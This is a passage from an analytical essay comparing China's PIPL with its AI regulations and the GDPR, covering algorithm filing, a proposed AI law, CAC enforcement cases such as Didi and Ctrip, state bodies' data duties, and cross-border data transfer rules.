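Large parts of the three texts have no counterpart in the PIPL. Article 6 of the recommendation rules requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Article 11 requires them to display content that fits those values prominently on front pages, in hot search terms and in pop-up windows, and to set up ways for staff to intervene there manually. The deep synthesis rules require adherence to the "correct political direction", and the generative AI measures require providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the party's official list of national virtues.

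Algorithm filing is also new. Under Article 24 of the recommendation rules, a service with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities" must file within ten working days of starting. It submits the type of algorithm, where the service uses it, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. If the filing is complete, the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the service must display. The later rules on deep synthesis and generative AI use the same system. Sheehan reports that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one per algorithm, and that CAC officials at first understood so little of the technology that company staff explained it in metaphors.

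Services that must file their algorithms also need a security assessment. Both requirements depend on a service's political reach, a test older than the PIPL. The CAC and the police ministry had used it in a 2018 regulation on forums, livestreams, chat groups and similar services. The PIPL's impact assessment depends instead on the risk to individuals. A bank's internal credit model can do great harm to an applicant but probably needs no filing, while a news app that recommends stories must file. Companies submit the algorithm filing to the CAC, but they keep the PIPL assessment themselves unless a regulator asks for it.

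Some of these duties work against data protection. Deep synthesis providers must verify each user's real identity, for example with a phone or identity card number, review what users enter and keep logs. A service that followed only the PIPL's principle of collecting as little as possible would hold much less data. Article 11 of the generative AI measures avoids an open conflict by forbidding only records kept "illegally", which does not cover records that another law requires.

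### Is data protection or content control the foundation?

Lawyers who advise companies often describe the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL as the base of Chinese AI governance and the AI rules as a layer on top. The opening articles and penalty clauses support that description. Sheehan starts from the political history and instead emphasizes information control, which he calls "a central goal of all three measures".

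State media first used the term "algorithmic recommendation" in 2017, in a campaign against ByteDance's news apps, whose software was selecting stories that the party wanted to select itself. Sheehan (2024) concludes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the content clauses reflect this original motive and that user rights and business rules appear to have come later. The protections for delivery workers, for example, followed a 2020 magazine article about how algorithms were putting couriers in danger. Sheehan identifies the "foundation" of China's AI regime as the first two AI rules themselves, together with the algorithm registry.

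The 2023 study explicitly excludes the PIPL, however, so it cannot show how much that law shaped the AI rules. It describes two further goals, dealing with AI's social effects and helping China to lead in the technology. The three experts in the DigiChina forum also traced the 2021 draft to several sources. Toner called much of it common sense, with some elements specific to China's controlled information environment. Creemers linked the pricing clause to the PIPL and the grading of algorithms by importance to the Data Security Law, but thought the draft was also the CAC's first comprehensive attempt to control how platforms rank and present content. Paul Triolo of the Paulson Institute put more weight on the power of Alibaba, Tencent and other platforms, whose business practices had provoked a backlash.

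The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) disagrees with both camps and argues that the generative AI measures offer the public little protection and mainly signal to industry that the state wants growth. The softened accuracy requirement fits this view, but the consent clause fits it less well, at least on paper, because it stayed in place when industry would have welcomed a looser one. The clause's practical value depends on enforcement. In DigiChina's August 2023 forum *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, the lawyer Hunter Dorwart wrote that, to his knowledge, no one had enforced the PIPL's provisions on automated decisions.

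The disagreement shrinks once we separate the government's motive for the AI rules from their legal authority. If China repealed the PIPL, the filing system, the security assessments and the duty to promote approved content would continue under the Cybersecurity Law and the 2000 regulation. The clauses on opting out, consent and deletion would lose the statute that defines their terms and sets the largest fines for breaking them. The PIPL is therefore the foundation of the parts of the AI rules that protect individuals, which are neither the oldest nor the most distinctive parts.

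### Four later texts

The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, draw heavily on the PIPL. Platforms that push content through automated decisions must offer an easy way to turn off personalisation and let users delete their tags. This right first appeared in a departmental rule, which ranks below a State Council regulation. The regulations also require handlers to delete or anonymise personal information that automated collection tools gather unnecessarily or without legally required consent. They did not add AI training to the PIPL's list of legal grounds, although an administrative regulation can extend that list.

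The labelling rules of September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file data. They draw very little on the PIPL. Article 1 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the Cybersecurity Law and the three earlier AI rules, but not the PIPL.

In January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law added the first general clause on AI in a Chinese national statute. The clause commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring. It does not depend on the PIPL. Yicai Global's *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom* reported at the draft stage that other parts of the amendment were meant to bring the law's personal data provisions into line with the PIPL and the Civil Code.

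The fourth text covers AI companions and other services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Five agencies issued it in April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. The connection with the PIPL is clearest in the draft of December 2025, which required separate consent before a company trained models on users' conversations or sensitive information. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* called this a burdensome change, because nearly all consumer AI products in China used such data by default and let people opt out. That default is hard to reconcile with the PIPL's requirement of explicit consent. The final measures also require a security assessment, which belongs to the other tradition. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a provider needs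 an assessment when it launches a service and when the service reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users.

### The AI law that has yet to come

In June 2023, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that the State Council would send a draft AI law to the legislature that year, but it did not do so. In August, a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its own proposal, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Developers would need a permit for any product on a "negative list" of risky AI and would only have to make a filing for other products. A new National AI Office would keep the list and normally decide on permit applications within 45 days.

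Two of the proposal's articles echo Article 24 of the PIPL. Article 36 would let users demand an explanation when an AI product has a large impact on their rights and interests. Article 8 would extend the PIPL's ban on unreasonable differential treatment beyond trading terms and protect organisations as well as individuals. Dorwart warned in the DigiChina forum that companies would struggle to match the proposal's roles of developer, provider and user with those in the PIPL. Mingli Shi, another contributor, recalled that scholars including Zhou Hanhua had also wanted a dedicated agency for personal data. The PIPL instead made the CAC the coordinator, and several ministries still share supervision.

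The proposal cites only the constitution as its basis. An AI law would have the same rank as the PIPL, so unlike departmental rules, it would not have the PIPL as its legal basis. It could set its own fines and create new grounds for using personal information in training.

Official interest in the AI law has fluctuated. The State Council listed it again in 2024 as a preparatory project. In April 2025, Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature, saw no immediate urgency and was reluctant to borrow the EU AI Act's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). But in March 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation, as Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported. In July, the National Development and Reform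 Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster work on the law itself.

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the commission, said that China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang said it would be accompanied by laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and by safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national AI law and gave no date for a draft. Scholars at Zhejiang University had published another proposal in October.

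The PIPL's history is a reason for caution about when an AI law will pass and how much of the scholars' drafts it will keep. The PIPL came sixteen years after Zhou Hanhua's draft, and by then, as DigiChina points out, technology had changed so much that little of the 2005 text survived. But the Standing Committee passed the law only ten months after taking up an official draft. A first reading there would be a much better sign that an AI law is close than another promise to speed up the work.

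## Enforcement, state bodies and data exports since 2021

Article 52 of the GDPR requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence" and bars them from taking instructions from anyone. The EU's Court of Justice had already interpreted the same words in the 1995 directive strictly when it ruled against Germany in 2010, because German state governments supervised the offices that oversaw companies' use of data. It held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the rule, a standard the CAC could not meet.

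### A party office as regulator

In March 2018, the State Council listed the CAC among the institutions directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee. In *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (DigiChina, 2022), the legal scholar Jamie Horsley infers that the CAC is apparently not formally an administrative agency, even when it does government work. The CAC also houses the secretariat of a party cybersecurity commission that Xi Jinping chairs, Creemers told Kuo in *In a League of Its Own* (2023).

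Horsley's practical concern is the CAC's accountability. In 2022 the CAC published no budget, organisation chart or annual report on open government information, although most ministries publish all three. Its procedural rules at the time let companies appeal against its penalties or sue, but it had written those rules for online content. In June 2023 the CAC replaced them with rules that also cover penalties for misusing personal information.

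The CAC coordinates enforcement but shares it with several ministries. On 2 April 2026, the CAC, the industry ministry and the police ministry jointly announced a campaign covering apps, advertising, education, health care, transport and finance, according to China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026). Prosecutors can also sue on the public's behalf when a handler harms many people. China Daily's *China intensifies crackdown on misuse of personal data* (2026) reports 4,086 such public interest cases in the first eleven months of 2025, and criminal charges against more than 5,400 people. The number of public interest cases may have peaked earlier, since *Authoritarian Privacy* (Jia, 2024) cites 5,188 for the first nine months of 2022.

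### Didi and Ctrip

The largest fine under the PIPL came less than nine months after the law took effect. On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about 1.2 billion dollars), and its chairman and chief executive 1 million yuan each. Bird & Bird's *Cybersecurity China* (2022) reports that the CAC found 16 violations of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL. The CAC said Didi had unlawfully collected almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and 107 million items of passengers' face data. Mayer Brown (2022) called the fine the largest for data protection anywhere, well above the 877 million dollars that Amazon faced under the GDPR. Ireland's regulator imposed a larger one in May 2023, when it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

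The Didi case began as a cybersecurity review, which the CAC opened in July 2021, two days after Didi raised 4.4 billion dollars on the New York stock market, reportedly against the regulator's wishes. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2022), Mingli Shi pointed out that the CAC based its fine against Didi on the PIPL clause allowing penalties of up to 5% of annual turnover, and that the limits in the other two laws it cited, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, are much lower. Shi objected that the CAC had applied the PIPL retroactively and had signed the decision alone, although the law gives it only a coordinating role.

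Neither objection is conclusive. The CAC said the violations continued from 2015 until 2022, so some occurred while the PIPL was in force, and Article 60 includes the CAC among the departments that can enforce the law. But outsiders cannot check how much of the fine was for violations after the PIPL took effect in November 2021, because the CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Jia concludes that privacy was overstated as a reason for punishing Didi but was not merely a pretext.

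Four years later, in July 2026, the CAC's Shanghai office announced a fine of 10 million yuan against the travel company Ctrip for exporting personal information without the required security assessment. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls this the highest fine so far for breaking the data export rules. The announcement did not specify what Ctrip had exported or where. Article 66 allows fines above 1 million yuan only in "grave" circumstances, so the regulator must have considered the violation serious. The fine was only roughly 0.02% of the parent group's 2024 revenue of about 53 billion yuan.

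### The cases of September 2026

On 15 September 2026 the CAC published ten recent cases. The notice, as republished by Xinhua, includes no company names or fine amounts. Four cases concern hacked or badly secured systems and are based on the Cybersecurity Law, two of them also on the Data Security Law. The other six involve the PIPL or the AI rules.

| Company | Conduct | Legal grounds | Penalty |
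|---|---|---|---|
| Property company, Chongqing | Used more than ten cameras to collect over 5,000 face records, then used them to identify customers and for marketing with estate agents, without separate consent | PIPL; Network Data Security Management Regulations | Warning and fine |
| Technology company, Shanghai | Collected more than it needed through a Windows program from 2022 and sent it abroad with users' names, phone numbers and passwords, without a security assessment | PIPL; 2024 data export rules | Fine |
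| Operator of a running app, Zhejiang | Withheld the running function from users who refused access to location, phone and storage all at once | PIPL; Network Data Security Management Regulations | Warning |
| Maker of a car device, Guangdong | Left vehicle data open to anyone without a login and sent personal information unencrypted | Cybersecurity Law; PIPL; Network Data Security Management Regulations | Warning |
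| Operator of an AI chat and image service, Sichuan | Put neither visible nor hidden labels on AI content and skipped the security assessment | Deep synthesis rules; labelling rules; 2018 security assessment rules | Order to take the service offline |
| Operator of two chatbot websites, Jiangsu | Relayed several companies' language models to users without a security assessment | Generative AI measures; 2018 security assessment rules | Warning |

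The Chongqing company would probably have broken European law too, because the GDPR normally requires explicit consent before a business uses face data to identify customers. HexCode (2026) says in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* that this is the first published case it has seen under Article 26 of the PIPL, which allows cameras in public places only for public security, unless people separately consent to another use.

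The CAC did not cite the PIPL in either of the two AI cases. In both, it named a risk to "content security", not to personal information.

None of the ten cases concerns automated decisions under Article 24. Luo (2026), in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, identifies three priorities in this year's enforcement, and automated decisions are not among them. The three are data exports, data collection by apps and the third-party code built into them, and security incidents.

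### Audits and large platforms

Article 54 of the PIPL also requires companies to audit their own compliance regularly. Under CAC measures in force since May 2025, a handler with information on more than 10 million people must do so at least every two years, and regulators can order an outside audit after a large leak or where they see serious risks. The GDPR lets authorities audit companies but sets no such schedule. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) notes that the CAC also began to require companies to tell it who their personal information protection officers are.

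In November 2025 the CAC proposed further duties for platforms with more than 50 million registered or 10 million monthly active users. Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* translates the draft in full. Each platform's personal information protection officer would have to be a manager with Chinese nationality and no foreign residence permit, and could veto decisions on personal information and report directly to the CAC. Platforms would have to store personal information from their Chinese operations in data centres in China, run by a manager who meets the same nationality rule. Another draft, from August 2026, would make large companies register and set up an oversight committee, according to China Briefing's *China Large-Scale PI Processors* (2026).

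Under the GDPR, a data protection officer has no veto and may be of any nationality, but the company may not instruct the officer on how to do the job. The Chinese draft would give the officer more power inside the company and closer ties to the state.

### When the state handles the data

Article 33 applies the PIPL to "state organs", which include courts, prosecutors and legislatures as well as ministries and local governments. Under Article 34, they must stay within their legal powers and use no more information than their statutory duties require. Article 35 requires them to notify people, except where the law requires secrecy or notice would impede their duties. Under Article 36, they must store the information in mainland China and assess the security risks before sending any abroad. Article 37 extends these rules to other organisations that perform public functions by law. State bodies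 seldom need consent, because Article 13 lets a handler use information that is necessary for a statutory duty.

In DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), an analysis of the first draft, Horsley doubted that anyone could enforce these duties and called them largely aspirational. When a state body breaks the rules, its superiors order a correction and discipline the officials. People can sue government agencies in principle, but Horsley saw no clear procedure for suing a court or a legislature. Article 50 of the final text improved matters slightly by providing a right to sue that should cover agencies. DigiChina still could not tell whether state bodies must appoint protection officers, conduct audits and report leaks as companies do.

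Creemers thinks the PIPL is deliberately weak against the state. In DigiChina's 2021 forum on the algorithm rules, he wrote that recent Chinese laws, including the PIPL, give people more rights as consumers and employees but avoid giving them strong enforceable rights against the state.

As written, however, the PIPL's articles on state bodies have close European equivalents. Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR lets public authorities use data without consent for tasks in the public interest. Article 23 lets EU or national law restrict people's rights, including the right to be informed, for purposes such as national security and fighting crime. The GDPR does not cover national security, a separate directive covers police work, and member states may exempt public bodies from fines. These provisions could illustrate Li and Chen's expectation that the two systems will converge in principle and diverge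 in practice.

The larger difference is who can review an exception. A restriction under Article 23 of the GDPR must be made by a legislative measure, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. European courts check whether these conditions are met. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government's SyRI system, which combined data from many agencies to flag possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. Under Article 35 of the PIPL, a Chinese agency can decide for itself that notice would impede its work, and no independent authority checks that decision.

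Xixin Wang, a law professor at Peking University, argues in the chapter *China* (*Italian Journal of Public Law*, 2026) that Article 24 should bind public agencies, because Article 33 applies the whole law to them and makes no exception for automated decisions. People could then demand an explanation from an agency, as they can from a bank. But Wang writes that no citizen in China has yet sued the government over an automated administrative decision. That claim does not cover other suits against agencies over personal information. Jia's search of the national judgments database in August 2023 found one administrative case among 165 entries mentioning the PIPL, though the database is incomplete.

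People have grievances against state bodies despite the lack of lawsuits. In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 people red to stop them from travelling to protest over frozen bank deposits. A red code severely restricted a person's movements. Wang reports that the public was outraged but only a few low-ranking officials were demoted, which left the impression that the PIPL was more or less powerless against the state.

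State bodies sometimes have to correct how they handle personal data. Jia describes a county agricultural bureau in Jiangxi that published the identity numbers, addresses and bank accounts of more than a thousand farmers, and removed them after prosecutors intervened. According to Jia, a common reason for such corrections is apparently careless publication rather than intrusive surveillance.

### Jia's explanation

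Jia argues that the Chinese state, though it watches its citizens closely, protects their privacy because it needs popular support. Growth, foreign influence and national security explain only part of Chinese privacy law. In 2019, for example, the legislature's legal office objected to rules in Gansu and Inner Mongolia that let traffic police search drivers' phone records after accidents. The rules had almost no bearing on trade or security, but many drivers resented such searches. On Jia's account, the party uses privacy law to present itself as the people's guardian against criminals, greedy companies and sloppy local officials. This may also make people more tolerant of the central government's surveillance.

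There is good evidence of how the party presents the law. Xi's report to the 2022 party congress mentions personal information only once, next to food and drug safety, and official articles describe the PIPL as care for the people. The evidence of the party's motive is weaker, because state media would probably describe any popular law that way. The effect on attitudes to surveillance is a psychological hypothesis that Jia does not test.

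The September 2026 cases partly fit Jia's theory. Hidden uses of face data and a running app that demands access to the phone are the everyday annoyances Jia has in mind. The export cases fit less well, because few customers know where a company keeps its servers and national security is the more obvious reason to pursue them.

### Sending data abroad

A company that wants to send personal information out of China must normally take one of three routes under Article 38. It can pass a security assessment by the CAC, obtain certification from a specialised body, or sign the CAC's standard contract with the foreign recipient. Whichever route it takes, it must ensure that the recipient meets the PIPL's standard of protection. Article 39 requires it to tell individuals who the recipient is and why it will receive their information, and to obtain their separate consent. Under Article 40, operators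 of critical infrastructure and handlers whose volume of personal information reaches a threshold set by the CAC must store that information in China and pass the assessment before exporting it.

The GDPR also allows data exports under standard contracts or certification, but it does not generally require companies to keep data in the EU. A company using the standard contract normally assesses the risks itself, without asking a regulator first.

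In March 2024 the CAC exempted many ordinary exports from all three routes. A company no longer has to use one of them to export data needed for a contract with the customer, such as the details for a flight, a hotel booking or a foreign payment. Most companies are also exempt if they export non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year. The security assessment remains compulsory for exports covering at least 1 million people, or at least 10,000 if the information is sensitive. China Briefing infers that Ctrip must have exported more data than its bookings required, because the contract exemption would otherwise have applied.

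The Guangzhou Internet Court has made a similar distinction between transfers needed for a booking and transfers for marketing. Mayer Brown's *Guangzhou Internet Court issues the first decision on cross-border transfer* (2024) describes the judgment as the first on such transfers under the PIPL. In 2022 a customer booked a hotel in Myanmar through a French hotel group, then discovered that the group's privacy policy allowed it to share his information with recipients around the world. The court accepted that transfers to the hotel in Myanmar and the group's reservation system in France were necessary for the contract. Sharing the information with business partners and marketing staff elsewhere was not necessary, so the group needed separate consent.

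The group argued that the customer had consented by clicking "I agree". The court ruled that one click on a general policy is not consent to a particular export, and that the 20,000-word policy did not make clear who would receive the information or in which countries. It ordered the group to apologise, pay 20,000 yuan (about 2,800 dollars) and delete the data. It also let the customer sue without first asking the company to show or delete his information, which should make similar claims easier. A European court would probably have rejected this consent too, since consent to a transfer under Article 49 of the GDPR must be explicit and follow a warning about the risks.

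### Chinese law before a European regulator

The Irish Data Protection Commission had to assess Chinese law when it investigated TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In May 2025 it announced a €530 million fine, including €485 million for letting staff in China access European users' data remotely. TikTok had relied on the EU's standard contract, which is sufficient only if the data receives protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. Its own legal assessment had found that Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence differed materially from EU standards. The Commission decided that TikTok had not shown how its safeguards dealt with possible access under those laws, and ordered it to suspend the transfers unless it complied within six months.

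TikTok appealed and said that the Chinese authorities had never asked it for European users' data. It had weakened its position by telling the inquiry that none of this data was on servers in China, then admitting in April 2025 that some had been.

The decision does not rule out every transfer to China, because it depended on what TikTok could demonstrate. But the PIPL's resemblance to the GDPR helped the company little, since the Commission was concerned with the laws that give Chinese state agencies access to data. Like the Irish inquiry, the CAC's security assessment examines the law of the receiving country, but it must also weigh the risks to China's national security and public interest. The CAC can therefore block an export even if the people concerned would be well protected abroad.
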